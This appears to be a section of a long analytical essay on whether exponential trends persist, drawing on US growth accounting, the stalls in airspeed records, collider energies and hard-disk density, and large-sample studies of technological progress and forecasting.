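The trend in United States income per person is much older. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, put its average growth from 1870 to 2007 at 2.03 percent a year, which doubles income about every 35 years. The line is only roughly straight. Growth was 1.76 percent a year before 1929, 2.50 percent from 1950 to 1973 and 1.82 percent from 1973 to 1995, so the doubling time varied between 28 and 40 years. Part of the difference between the earlier and later periods comes from changes in how statisticians measure prices and output.

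The United States is also a favorable case for steady growth. Britain was substantially richer than the United States early in the twentieth century but had lost its lead by 1929. Japan's income per person reached 86 percent of the American level in 1995 and then fell back to 75 percent. A similar chart for either country would make steady growth look less like a general rule.

Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, had earlier asked how American growth could be so steady when some of its causes were changing quickly. Jones (2002) notes in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* that the average American adult had about 8.5 years of schooling in 1950 and 12.5 in 1993. Over the same period, the share of workers doing research in France, West Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States more than quadrupled. Standard growth theories imply that such changes should raise the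 growth rate, at least for a while, but it hardly moved.

Jones's model relies on a difference between ideas and other goods. A new tractor helps one farmer, but any number of people can use a new idea at once, so income per person depends on the total stock of ideas discovered anywhere. That stock grows with the number of researchers. There can be more researchers because a larger share of workers do research, which Jones calls rising research intensity, or because there are more workers. Apart from two small terms, his equation is:

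growth in output per hour = 0.07 × yearly gain in schooling + γ × growth in research intensity + γ × growth in the workforce

The 0.07 is the usual estimate that an extra year of school raises a worker's output by 7 percent. Schooling rose by 0.09 years per year, which contributes 0.63 percentage points of annual growth. γ measures how strongly income responds to the number of researchers. With γ at 0.268, doubling that number eventually raises income by about 20 percent. Research intensity grew by 3.6 percent a year, which contributes 0.97 points, and the workforce grew by 1.2 percent a year, which contributes 0.32 points.

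Fernald and Jones repeated the exercise for a longer period with a different measure of workers' skills. In another version, *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) also included as sources more people in paid work and the removal of barriers that had kept talented people out of skilled jobs.

| Contribution to yearly growth, in percentage points | Jones, 1950–1993 | Fernald and Jones, 1950–2007 | Jones, since the 1950s |
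|---|---|---|---|
| Education and skills | 0.63 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Research intensity | 0.97 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Population | 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Everything else | 0.08 | About 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The first two columns describe output per hour and the third describes income per person, so they are not exactly comparable. The split is also uncertain, because in 2002 Jones chose the value of γ that made the contributions add up to exactly 2 percent. His separate statistical estimates of γ ranged from about 0.05 to 0.33, which would put population's contribution between 0.06 and 0.40 percentage points.

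The count of researchers covers only science and engineering work that requires a four-year degree, so it probably left out the young Steve Jobs and Bill Gates. Companies have also organized research more formally over time, which could make the rise in researchers look larger than it was. Jones therefore tried halving the growth in research intensity. Education and research intensity still accounted for 75 percent of growth, down from 80 percent, and population's share rose from about 16 to 25 percent.

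### What remains when the temporary sources stop

Jones distinguishes two kinds of steady growth. On a balanced growth path, growth can continue at the same rate forever. On what he calls a constant growth path, the rate is steady only because some inputs keep rising, and it has to fall when they stop rising. He concludes that the United States has been on a constant growth path. While the inputs are still rising, the recorded growth rate looks the same on both paths.

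He considered whether the separate effects might have offset one another through "an amazing coincidence" but thought it more plausible that each input had grown at a fairly steady rate. As with chip complexity before 1975, several drivers grew at the same time and none had yet stopped, so this is not a succession of S-curves.

Education and research intensity cannot rise forever, because a person can't spend a whole life in school and the share of workers doing research can't exceed 100 percent. Education is closer to its limit. Years of schooling rose quickly for Americans born in the first half of the twentieth century, more slowly for those born after 1950, and not at all for the most recent groups in Fernald and Jones's data. Their model doesn't require schooling to level off, since people could stay in school longer as they live longer.

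The share of workers doing research is much further from its upper limit. In 1993, a little over 0.75 percent of American workers were researchers. If that share grew by 3.6 percent a year, it would take about 70 years to reach 10 percent. It will probably stop growing long before it reaches that limit, but the model does not predict when.

Removing education from Jones's 2002 figures leaves growth of about 1.4 percent a year, which doubles income in about 50 years. Once research intensity also levels off, only the contribution of population is left:

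long-run growth = γ × growth in the workforce = 0.268 × 1.2 percent = 0.32 percent a year

Income would then double about every 217 years instead of every 35. Fernald and Jones's figure of 0.4 percent gives a doubling time of about 170 years. Even these rates require the population to keep growing. In 2023 Jones pointed out that women in rich countries have 1.7 children on average, fewer than the roughly two needed to keep a population constant. If the number of researchers eventually shrinks, growth in the model ends.

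If research intensity stopped rising today, growth from new ideas would slow gradually. Fernald and Jones model the yearly flow of new ideas as proportional to the number of researchers multiplied by a power of the existing stock of ideas. They estimate that this power is negative, so each discovery makes the next one harder. The solution to their equation implies that growth from ideas would take about 40 years to fall by half, from 1.6 to 0.8 percent a year.

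### Whether new sources arrive by mechanism or by luck

People have long been able to make similar arguments about temporary sources of growth, and new sources have kept appearing. In the 2023 paper, Jones suggests that growth may have stayed at 2 percent because a major new technology arrived every few decades, such as the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine or semiconductors. None of these raised the long-run growth rate, which fits the idea that each replaced a source that was fading. This applies the succession account to a whole economy, but Jones offers it as a possibility and does not measure what each technology contributed or when it faded.

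The timing of other sources looks more like luck. White men held 94 percent of jobs as doctors, lawyers and managers in the United States in 1960 and 60 percent in 2010. Opening these professions to other people raised output, but it probably didn't happen because growth was about to slow. China awarded almost no doctorates in science and engineering in 1978, but by 2010 it awarded 25 percent more than the United States. Its researchers began to matter to the rest of the world at about the time American schooling leveled off, but China's reforms were almost certainly not a response to American schooling.

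Rising research intensity is a more plausible mechanism, since companies have reason to fund more research as long as it is profitable. But the 2002 model takes the share of researchers as given, so it can't show that research expands when another source of growth weakens, or whether past patterns will continue. Fernald and Jones describe futures in which ideas become easier to find, arrive in waves or run out, all consistent with the same past. They also consider machines that take over human work, which could raise growth, and Jones later treated AI as possibly the latest technology to postpone a slowdown.

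The record since 2003 suggests that replacements have not fully kept up. In American private business, total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain, grew by 1.1 percent a year from 1990 to 2003 and by 0.6 percent after that. In manufacturing, its growth fell from 1.6 to 0.4 percent. Growth in the number of researchers also slowed after 2002, from 3.2 to 2.1 percent a year in the United States and from 3.3 to 0.5 percent in Japan. Jones offers this as one possible reason for the productivity slowdown, but it is unlikely to be the only one, because in the model slower growth in researchers takes decades to halve productivity growth.

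Yet a straight line at 2.0 percent a year still fits his chart of income per person, which runs to 2022. Losing half a percentage point of growth for 19 years would leave income about 9 percent below its old path. On a log plot that covers a 16-fold rise, this gap is about 3 percent of the height, smaller than the economy's ordinary ups and downs.

Average schooling in the workforce keeps rising for decades after young people stop getting more education than their parents, because less educated workers are still retiring. Anyone who looked at schooling by year of birth could therefore have seen that this source of growth was ending long before the change reached the income figures. The same check is possible for any trend that depends on growing inputs, including AI progress that depends on growing training compute.

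## Trends that stalled although substitutes existed: airspeed, accelerators and hard disks

Chips and American incomes stayed close to their trend lines because new methods or extra effort made up for the drivers that faded. Airspeed records, the energy of particle accelerators and the recording density of hard disks also rose for decades as one technology replaced another, but then they stalled. Engineers in each field had identified a successor technology, and the one for airspeed had already flown. The successors failed to continue the trends for different reasons.

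### Airspeed after 1965

The first official airspeed record, in 1906, was 41 kilometers an hour. By 1965 the record was 3,332, so it had doubled about every nine years. Three generations of aircraft produced these records.

| Period | Type of aircraft | Official record at start and end (km/h) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906–1939 | Propeller | 41 to 755 | 7.7 years |
| 1945–1962 | Turbojet | 976 to 2,681 | 11 years |
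| 1965–1976 | Turbojet that works partly as a ramjet | 3,332 to 3,530 | About 135 years |

The airspeed trend line was never very straight, since more than half of the doublings in propeller aircraft speed came before the First World War. But propeller speeds did level off, and turbojets took over just as that happened. The fastest straight-line run by a piston-engined airplane in level flight, in 2017, was 855 kilometers an hour, only 13 percent above the 1939 record.

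The American SR-71 reconnaissance plane set the 1976 record with a turbojet that, at high speed, sent part of the incoming air around most of the compressor and straight to the afterburner. In this mode the engine worked somewhat like a ramjet, which has no compressor and relies on the plane's own speed to compress the air. The FAI, the international federation that certifies aviation records, later retired the record because of a rule change, but its official entry, *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, lists it under turbojets. The number of S-curves in the airspeed record therefore depends on whether one counts the SR-71's engine as a new technology or as a late turbojet.

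On October 3, 1967, nine years before the SR-71 set its record, the rocket-powered X-15 flew twice as fast with a pilot on board, reaching 7,274 kilometers an hour, or 6.7 times the speed of sound. The X-15 doesn't count for the jet record, and it was a poor replacement for a jet. According to NASA's *X-15 Hypersonic Research Aircraft*, a bomber had to carry it to about 45,000 feet, its engine burned for 80 to 120 seconds, and it then glided down to land on a dry lakebed. The three X-15s made 199 flights, and the program ended in 1968.

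In Air & Space's *Why We Miss the X-15*, the historian Richard Hallion and Mark Lewis, then the Air Force's chief scientist, blame a series of decisions for the lack of a successor. Engineers had planned an X-15 with triangular wings and wanted to test a scramjet, a ramjet in which the air stays supersonic while the fuel burns, but the X-15 carried only a dummy engine. In the 1970s the government turned down two more proposals, a crewed aircraft that would reach about Mach 7 and a small version of the space shuttle. Money was short because the shuttle cost so much.

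The next large project, the X-30, aimed for Mach 25. Lewis argues that it failed because its planners tried to reach that speed in one jump and trusted computer simulations instead of testing step by step. Intel made a similar mistake when it tried to fit too large a gain into its 10-nanometer generation. Hallion and Lewis both wanted more hypersonic research, so they had reason to emphasize bad decisions over lack of demand. But their account also shows how few customers there were, since every project they mention depended on the government and none had a commercial buyer.

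### Who would have paid for more speed

According to FlightGlobal, many people at the airlines and at Boeing in the late 1960s expected supersonic airliners to take over and thought Boeing's new 747 had a limited future. The British engineer Barnes Wallis predicted that an airliner would fly at 2,700 knots, about 5,000 kilometers an hour, by the 1980s. Then the fuel crisis of the early 1970s made operating costs and passenger capacity more important than speed.

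Air forces also lost interest in faster aircraft, because ballistic missiles and spy satellites could do much of the work of very fast bombers and reconnaissance planes without a crew. *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier*, in Invention & Technology, puts the practical limit at about Mach 2.5 for military aircraft and below Mach 1 for civil ones, and dates both limits to the 1960s. Lockheed built only 32 SR-71s, and nobody had ordered a faster replacement by the time the last ones retired in the late 1990s. Ammous (2017), in *Slowdown*, goes further and calls the trend a reversal, because airplanes in service can no longer match the speeds of four decades earlier and commercial flights take longer than they used to.

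Speeds kept rising outside crewed jets. NASA's uncrewed X-43A flew at 10,870 kilometers an hour on a scramjet in 2004, and the HTV-2, a hypersonic glider, reached about 21,000 in 2010. Rockets launched both vehicles. A chart of the fastest uncrewed vehicles would show no stall in the 1970s, and a chart of the speeds available to passengers would show an even earlier stall.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that experts could have foreseen the end of the airspeed trend. In its account, an engineer could have calculated that ramjets reach their limit at about 3,500 kilometers an hour, and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next technology. The engineering claim is doubtful, because ramjets can work at up to about Mach 5, well over 5,000 kilometers an hour. The lower figure was the limit of the SR-71 and its engine.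 The economic claim is better supported, but the economist would have had to disagree with much of the aviation industry.

Interest in high-speed aircraft has recently returned. Hermeus, an American startup, flew its uncrewed Quarterhorse Mk 2.1 faster than sound in May 2026 and hopes to pass Mach 2 with the next version, according to Trevithick (2026) in *High-Speed Aircraft Startup Hermeus Joins Forces With Northrop Grumman*. The company plans to challenge the SR-71's speed with a later model, the Mk 3, according to New Atlas' *Quarterhorse 2.1 takes flight on way to beating 50-year-old SR-71 record* (2026). The Mk 3's engine would switch from turbine to ramjet in flight, which engineers have long wanted because ramjets can't start from a standstill. Funding remains uncertain. The Air Force awarded a contract for a reusable hypersonic prototype in 2022, but Trevithick writes that the program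 ran into budget problems and that its status was unclear by 2024.

### The Livingston chart

Physicists accelerate particles and smash them together to study what comes out. In the 1950s the accelerator builder Stanley Livingston plotted the energy of these machines against the year they started. On a log plot, the record energies formed a nearly straight line, although the energy of each type of machine leveled off.

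The unit of energy is the electronvolt (eV), which is what an electron gains when it crosses one volt. A GeV is a billion electronvolts and a TeV is a trillion. Early accelerators fired a beam at a stationary target, while colliders fire two beams at each other, which wastes much less energy on pushing the debris forward. To put both on one chart, physicists convert a collider's energy into the beam energy that would produce the same collisions in a stationary target:

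equivalent beam energy ≈ (collision energy)² / (2 × 0.938 GeV)

The 0.938 GeV is the energy in a proton's mass. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, has a design collision energy of 14,000 GeV, which converts to an equivalent energy of about 100 million GeV, or 10¹⁷ eV. Because the formula squares the collision energy, a trend is twice as steep on a log plot when it is measured in equivalent energy.

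Palmer, in *High Energy Colliders* (1997), found that equivalent energy had grown about 33-fold per decade for six decades, which would be about 5.7-fold per decade in collision energy. Shiltsev, in *High-energy Particle Colliders* (2014), found a faster pace for colliders alone, whose collision energy rose about tenfold per decade until the early 1990s.

Succession explains the earlier part of this line well. *Collider Experiment* describes one of the changes. Before 1952, circular accelerators guided their beams with magnets that focused the particles only weakly. The beam spread out, so the magnets had to enclose a wide space, and designers expected the method to become impractical at about 10 GeV. Then physicists discovered that alternately squeezing and spreading the beam with magnets keeps it narrow overall. The magnets could be much smaller, and energies kept rising. Colliding beams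 and superconducting magnets later provided further gains.

*The International Linear Collider* (2007) recounts that in the 1950s the physicist Enrico Fermi imagined an accelerator ring around the whole Earth with a beam energy of 5 × 10¹⁵ eV. He calculated from the Livingston curve that it could be built in 1994 for $170 billion. By 1994 the largest American collider, the Tevatron near Chicago, ran at a collision energy of 1.8 TeV, equivalent to a beam of 1.7 × 10¹⁵ eV hitting a stationary target. Fermi's energy forecast for 40 years ahead was therefore only about a factor of three too high, but he was wrong about how accelerators would reach such energies. The Tevatron's ring was only about six kilometers around and used colliding beams, which his calculation left out.

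### The cancelled collider and the price of the next step

The next machine on the trend line was the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) in Texas, with a planned energy of 40 TeV, 22 times the 1.8 TeV that the Tevatron had reached in the late 1980s. If the SSC had opened around 2000, collision energy would have continued to rise about tenfold per decade. But the cost estimate kept growing, and Congress canceled the project in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion.

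The LHC became the energy leader instead. It was cheaper partly because CERN put it in an existing 27-kilometer tunnel, whereas the SSC needed 87 kilometers of new tunnel. The LHC first collided beams in 2009 and reached 13 TeV in 2015. That was seven times the Tevatron's energy after a little under 30 years, or one doubling per decade. Energy had previously doubled every three years.

The slowdown did not show at first on a chart of the long trend. In 1997 Palmer expected the LHC to open in 2005 and to continue the Livingston line almost exactly. The Tevatron had been a factor of about nine above that line in the late 1980s, so the LHC could fall on it even after a long pause in growth. By the time the LHC reached 13 TeV, it was a factor of about 35 below the line.

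Shiltsev (2014), in *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators*, shows why the next step was so hard to pay for. He compared the costs of 17 large accelerators, some built and some only planned, and found that a simple formula matched them to within about 30 percent:

cost = 2 × √(tunnel length / 10 km) + β × √(energy / 1 TeV) + 2 × √(power / 100 MW)

The result is in billions of 2014 dollars. β is about 2 for superconducting magnets and 10 for the superconducting cavities that accelerate electrons in a straight line. A proposed 100 TeV proton collider with 100 kilometers of tunnel and 400 megawatts of power would cost 6.3 + 20 + 4, or about $30 billion. Shiltsev estimated that the world's particle physicists could afford about $10 billion, if they spent a third of their $3 billion yearly budget on one machine for a decade.

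Spending on magnets grows with the square root of energy, so a machine with 100 times the energy needs only ten times the spending. This probably explains part of a fall in cost that *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018) attributes to better technology. After inflation, CERN's Proton Synchrotron, which opened in 1959, cost 60 million Swiss francs to build per GeV of collision energy, and the LHC cost 0.3 million. Cost per GeV fell 200-fold, but collision energy rose nearly 2,000-fold, so the LHC still cost about ten times as much in total. With the same technology, physicists would have to triple their spending on magnets each decade to raise energy tenfold, and their budgets did not grow that fast.

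Some substitutes had lower estimated costs, but none was ready. Shiltsev estimated about $13 billion for a 6 TeV collider that uses muons, heavier relatives of electrons. Muons decay within microseconds, and nobody has built such a machine. Replacing the LHC's magnets with ones more than twice as strong would raise its energy to 33 TeV for perhaps $5 billion, but those magnets still needed development. Experiments with plasma, a gas of charged particles, have accelerated electrons by 30 to 100 GeV per meter, but only over a few centimeters to a meter. A full collider would have to link dozens to hundreds of such stages, and the cost of its parts would have to fall more than tenfold.

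Electron colliders are the clearest case of a working substitute that nobody has paid for. Electrons in a ring lose energy as radiation, and the loss rises steeply with energy. According to *The International Linear Collider*, a 250 GeV beam in a ring as large as the LHC's would lose 80 GeV on every lap. A linear collider avoids this loss by accelerating the electrons in a straight line. Engineers made superconducting cavities 20 times cheaper for the same acceleration by raising the acceleration per meter fivefold and cutting production cost by a factor of four. They finished a technical design for a 0.5 TeV linear collider in 2013. Shiltsev estimated its full cost at $13 to 19 billion, and no government has agreed to pay for it.

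Demand also changed. Shiltsev notes that after the early 1990s some physicists turned to electron colliders that run at much lower energies but produce enormous numbers of collisions, because their questions called for precision. The number of working colliders fell from nine to five in two decades. Still, a large and well-organized group of physicists wanted higher energies, whereas Mach 7 airplanes had no comparable group of customers. *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale*, written in 2000, laid out a series of machines that could stay near the Livingston lines up to 1,000 TeV if physicists were motivated and adequately funded. Funding did not keep up, although physicists remained motivated.

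### Hard disks and the wait for heat-assisted recording

A hard disk stores each bit as the magnetic direction of a tiny patch on a spinning platter. IBM's first disk drive, in 1956, fitted 2,000 bits into a square inch. By 2011 drives with about 625 billion bits per square inch were on sale, so density had doubled about every two years for 55 years.

New heads and recording methods sustained the growth. IBM's thin-film heads of 1979 were small enough to write narrower tracks. In 1991 IBM introduced heads whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field, which can read the weaker signals of smaller bits. More sensitive giant magnetoresistive heads followed in 1997. Perpendicular recording, which arrived in 2005, fits more bits on a disk by magnetizing them perpendicular to the surface instead of along it.

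The capacity of one 3.5-inch platter is a convenient measure of density, because the size of the platter has hardly changed.

| Year | Newest technology in the drive | Capacity per platter | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Magnetoresistive heads | 0.13 GB | |
| 1997 | Giant magnetoresistive heads | 3.4 GB | 1.3 years |
| 2011 | Perpendicular recording | 1,000 GB | 1.7 years |
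| 2024 | Heat-assisted recording | 3,000 GB | 8 years |
| 2026 | Heat-assisted recording | About 4,400 GB | About 4 years |

The 2026 figure assumes that the largest drive, which holds 44 terabytes, has ten platters. If capacity per platter had kept doubling every 1.7 years after 2011, it would now be about 100 times as high as it is.

The trend bent because of a limit that engineers had known about for years. A patch needs many magnetic grains to give a clear signal, so smaller patches need smaller grains. If the grains get too small, ordinary heat can flip their magnetic direction and erase the data. Engineers can choose a material that resists flipping, but then the head's magnetic field is too weak to write on it.

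Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) solves this by briefly heating the spot while the head writes. The material is easy to magnetize while hot and hard to change once it cools. This cycle must take less than a nanosecond. The spot is smaller than a lens can focus light, so the head needs a tiny metal antenna to concentrate the laser's energy. The head must do this billions of times without damaging itself or the neighboring tracks.

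Seagate, the manufacturer that pushed HAMR hardest, reached a trillion bits per square inch in the laboratory in 2012. In 2013 it expected to sell HAMR drives around 2016, and in 2017 it expected late 2018. It shipped the first ones to selected customers in late 2020. In January 2024 it announced drives with 3-terabyte platters, and volume production followed. In the meantime perpendicular recording had gone only from 1 to about 2 terabytes per platter, with help from smaller changes such as overlapping the tracks.

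While they waited, manufacturers increased capacity by adding platters instead. They filled drives with helium, which causes less drag than air, so that they could fit more and thinner platters. The largest drives went from about five platters to nine or ten. This nearly doubled capacity without any gain in density, but a drive of a fixed size has no space for many more such doublings.

Weak demand probably lengthened the delay. Yearly hard disk shipments peaked at about 650 million in 2010 and fell to 276 million by 2018, as solid-state drives replaced them in laptops. The number of manufacturers fell from six in 2009 to three in 2013, so a company that fell behind had fewer rivals to lose sales to. But data centers kept buying the largest drives available, so there was still a market for denser drives, and the main obstacle was making a head that would last.

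### Three causes and what an observer could have known

| | Airspeed | Accelerators | Hard disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth before the stall | Doubling every 9 years | Tenfold per decade | Doubling every 1.7 years |
| Growth afterwards | 6 percent in 11 years, then none | Doubling in about 10 years | Doubling in about 8 years, then faster |
| Next substitute | Rocket planes and scramjets | Larger rings, linear colliders, plasma | Heat-assisted recording |
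| State of the substitute at the stall | Rocket planes flying, scramjets untested | Large rings designed, plasma in the laboratory | Working in the laboratory |
| Main cause | No customer | Cost of the next step | Technical delay |

The causes of these stalls overlap, since a customer who wants something badly enough will pay for an expensive step, and money can shorten some delays. But they differ in what would have restarted growth. More funding would have built the SSC, whose technology was mostly ready. No realistic sum would have attracted passengers to a Mach 5 airliner at a fare that covered the fuel. HAMR needed years of work on reliability, and growth picked up when it arrived, though density did not return to its old path. The stall in processor clock speeds differs from all three because a physical limit left no substitute for faster clocks.

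A large collider takes well over a decade to plan and build, so it was clear after October 1993 that no accelerator would reach 40 TeV around 2000. A list of funded projects was a better guide than the Livingston chart, on which the trend still appeared intact in 1997.

Airspeed was harder to judge, because the technology looked promising and the industry was enthusiastic. In 1961 the writer G. Harry Stine extrapolated a curve of vehicle speeds and concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", according to *PREDICTION*, an online post from the 1990s. In 1968 the orders for aircraft faster than Mach 3 came from a small reconnaissance fleet and a research program about to close. That was reason to doubt the curve, but supersonic airliners also had orders then, and few people foresaw the fuel crisis that would end most of those orders.

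In hard disks, the readiness of the substitute, heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), was easy to misjudge. In 2009 Mark Kryder, Seagate's former chief technology officer, projected that if density kept growing at about 40 percent a year, a small two-platter drive would hold about 40 terabytes by 2020. The largest drives of 2020 held about 20, on nine larger platters. Kryder knew the technology as well as anyone, and the 2012 demonstration would have seemed to support his projection. Seagate's own release dates were a better guide. Over the four years from 2013 to 2017, the expected date for HAMR moved back by more than two years, so the expected wait shortened by less than two.

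A trend can continue, however, while its substitute spends a long time in the laboratory. The Japanese engineer Shun-ichi Iwasaki showed the advantages of perpendicular recording in 1976, 29 years before it went on sale. Density grew quickly throughout that period because the older method still had room to improve. In 2012, by contrast, perpendicular recording had only about one doubling of density left, and heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) was more than a decade from volume production.

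## What large samples of technologies show about selection

Moore's law became famous because it lasted, and airspeed became a standard example of a stall because it stopped rising so abruptly, so neither case shows how often straight trend lines persist. Testing the selection explanation requires a large sample of ordinary technologies. Several groups have assembled one, but their conclusions look incompatible, with some finding exponential growth almost everywhere and others finding long plateaus.

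### Exponential growth at very different speeds

*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) collects performance figures for 28 technological domains. A domain is a group of products that serve one function and rely on one body of knowledge. In all 28, a straight line fitted the logarithm of performance over time well, but the slopes differed greatly. Basnet and Magee report that performance doubles every 23 years in the slowest domains and every 17 months in the fastest. According to IPWatchdog, the fast domains included optical communications and 3-D printing, and the slow ones included batteries and combustion engines.

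Magee and colleagues also tested whether performance depended on effort, measured by the number of patents. The relationship fit well in fewer than half of the domains. Performance grew exponentially even where patents did not, which counts against the idea that one steadily growing input keeps the lines straight. However, patents are a crude measure of effort, and the number of researchers might have given a different result.

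Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, extended the work to 1,757 domains that cover 97 percent of United States patents. They estimated each domain's rate of improvement from how central its patents are in the network of patent citations. The rates run from 1.9 percent a year for mechanical hair and wrinkle removal to 228.8 percent for a type of network software. According to a summary by ITIF (2020), a technology policy institute, more than 60 percent of the domains improve by less than 12.5 percent a year. Performance in those domains takes about six years or longer to double, so the pace of chips is exceptional.

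These estimates can't show whether the lines are straight, because the method gives each domain a single, constant rate. Singh and colleagues had direct measurements for only about 30 domains, which contain less than 15 percent of the patents. They note that people have rarely measured performance in software and clinical medicine for long enough to calculate a rate.

### Forecasts tested against the past

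A line that fits past data well may still forecast badly. Researchers can test this by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available at an earlier date and comparing it with what happened. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) hindcasts the costs of 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each.

Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas. Under the generalized form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's came close behind. The differences between formulas were about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies. A formula that combined time and cumulative production fitted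 past costs well but forecast them so erratically that they dropped it from the comparison. Other models with many parameters, such as the six-wave fit to chip density, may have the same problem.

The two laws perform alike because production itself tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative production grows as e^(gt) and cost falls as production to the power −w, then:

cost ∝ (e^(gt))^(−w) = e^(−wgt)

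Production grew roughly exponentially for almost all 62 technologies. When production grows this way, Wright's law implies that cost falls by a constant percentage a year, as it does in the model by McNerney and colleagues when attempts grow steadily. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found that Wright's law predicted costs only slightly better than Moore's law. The two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

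A straight cost trend may therefore depend on growing production. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that annual production rarely fell much in their sample. Technologies in decline are mostly missing from it, so the data can't show what happens when production shrinks.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a similar set of cost data to work out how wrong a trend forecast is likely to be. They modeled cost as a random walk with drift:

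log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + random shock

Here μ, the drift, is the average yearly change. An ordinary regression treats a bad year as a temporary departure from a fixed line, but in a random walk, cost resumes falling at the old rate from wherever the bad year left it, with no tendency to catch up.

The forecast simply extends the average change over the last m years. Its expected squared error τ years ahead is proportional to

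τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from accumulated shocks, and the second from error in estimating the slope from only m years of data. With m at 5, the sum is 1.2 one year ahead, 30 ten years ahead and 100 twenty years ahead. The typical error grows with the square root of the sum, so it is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one.

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts, each using only the five yearly changes before the forecast date and looking no more than 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts. They were larger than independent shocks would produce, because good and bad years tend to come in runs, and a version of the model that allowed for this matched the data well. Using more years of history improved the forecasts, as expected if each technology's rate of improvement stays roughly constant. These results are good evidence that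 trends persist, since they come from forecasts instead of fitted lines.

Forecasts more than about 11 years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic about progress, as one would expect if some drivers were saturating. Few series are long enough to test such distant forecasts, though, so the evidence is thin.

Progress also varied much more from year to year than it appears to on a chart covering decades. The typical deviation from the average yearly improvement was about three-quarters of that average, plus two percentage points. A technology whose cost falls by about 10 percent a year on average would therefore fail to improve in about one year out of seven.

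If industries treated the trend line as a target, they would catch up after a delay. The random walk gave better forecasts than a fixed line, especially a few years ahead, which suggests that most technologies do not catch up. The series are too short for formal tests to settle this, and only a few of them are for chips, which did have an industry schedule.

Solar panel prices show how much uncertainty remains even after a long, fairly steady trend. They fell by about 10 percent a year for 33 years, to $0.82 per watt in 2013. Farmer and Lafond's model gives a central forecast of about $0.15 for 2030, with a 95 percent range from about $0.02 to nearly $1.20. They estimated about a 5 percent chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

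### Steps and long waits

Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, found a less orderly pattern in 25 technologies across six markets. They proposed a model called Step And Wait, in which performance stays flat between jumps, and both the jumps and the waits are irregular. They compared it with eight other models, including exponentials and S-curves.

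The Step And Wait model predicted better than the traditional models. Moore's law and Kryder's law, its hard disk equivalent, did not hold across markets or even for all the technologies in a single market. This is the pattern that stacked S-curves produce when their steps are too unequal to form a straight trend line.

Newer technologies improved faster than old ones. Technologies that had already taken many steps tended to take smaller, more frequent ones, so their trend lines would look smoother. When more technologies competed in a market, each improved in smaller steps with longer waits between them. One explanation Sood and colleagues consider is that competing technologies divide a limited supply of money and researchers. If so, having many possible successors may slow each one down, making it less certain that one will be ready on time.

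For *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), the research group AI Impacts marked by eye where 11 data series rose and where they leveled off. It found 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which averaged 21 years. The average fuel efficiency of farm tractors stopped improving in 1940 and stayed level for at least 30 years. Lasers raised the record for light intensity by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, and then the record did not rise for 19 years. Bridge spans did not grow for 45 years after 1937.

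Plateaus take up about 45 percent of the time in these series, but that figure is not representative of technology in general. Some of the series come from AI Impacts' own study of sudden jumps, which probably overrepresents technologies with uneven histories. Several of the plateaus also began around the Second World War, when research priorities changed.

### Why the findings clash

| Study | What it follows | Length of each series | How a technology enters the sample | Main result |
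|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magee and colleagues | Performance in 28 domains | Decades | Enough measurements exist | All fit an exponential |
| Nagy and colleagues | Cost of 62 technologies | 10 to 39 years | Unbroken data on cost and production of a stable product | Moore's law forecasts nearly as well as Wright's |
| Farmer and Lafond | Cost of 53 technologies | 8 to 79 years, often 15 to 20 | Cost fell by a statistically significant amount | Random walk around a steady rate |
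| Sood and colleagues | Performance of 25 technologies | About 32 years on average | Competes in one of six markets | Irregular steps and waits |
| AI Impacts | 11 measures, mostly records | 25 to 120 years | Appears in a book on innovation or a study of sudden jumps | Plateaus about as long as periods of growth |

Part of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things: an S-curve describes a single driver, while a cost trend is an aggregate. Phthalic anhydride, the chemical whose naphthalene process stalled after 1958 in the S-curve example, is also in Farmer and Lafond's sample. Its cost fell by about 8 percent a year over 18 years of data that end by the early 1970s. Both records can be correct, because larger plants or a new raw material can keep lowering a chemical's cost after one process stops improving.

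Selection also comes from which products count. Singh and colleagues define the long-term trend by record-breaking products only, and they exclude separate trends for individual companies, components and product generations. In their view, S-curves are short segments of a noisy exponential and do not hold up over longer periods. But if a technology jumped 16-fold every eight years and didn't improve in between, a yearly series would contain seven flat years for every jump. A series of records would contain only the jumps, which would lie on a straight line on a log scale.

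A good statistical fit can also hide a long plateau. Magee and colleagues measured fit with r², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, and treated values above 0.7 as good. Suppose a technology grows at a constant percentage rate for 30 years and then stops for 10. A straight line fitted to all 40 years on a log plot still has an r² of 0.96. If growth stops after 20 years and the plateau lasts another 20, r² is 0.8. Magee and colleagues knew that r² is not enough and also checked confidence intervals, but a test for whether a trend exists is poorly suited to finding where it ended.

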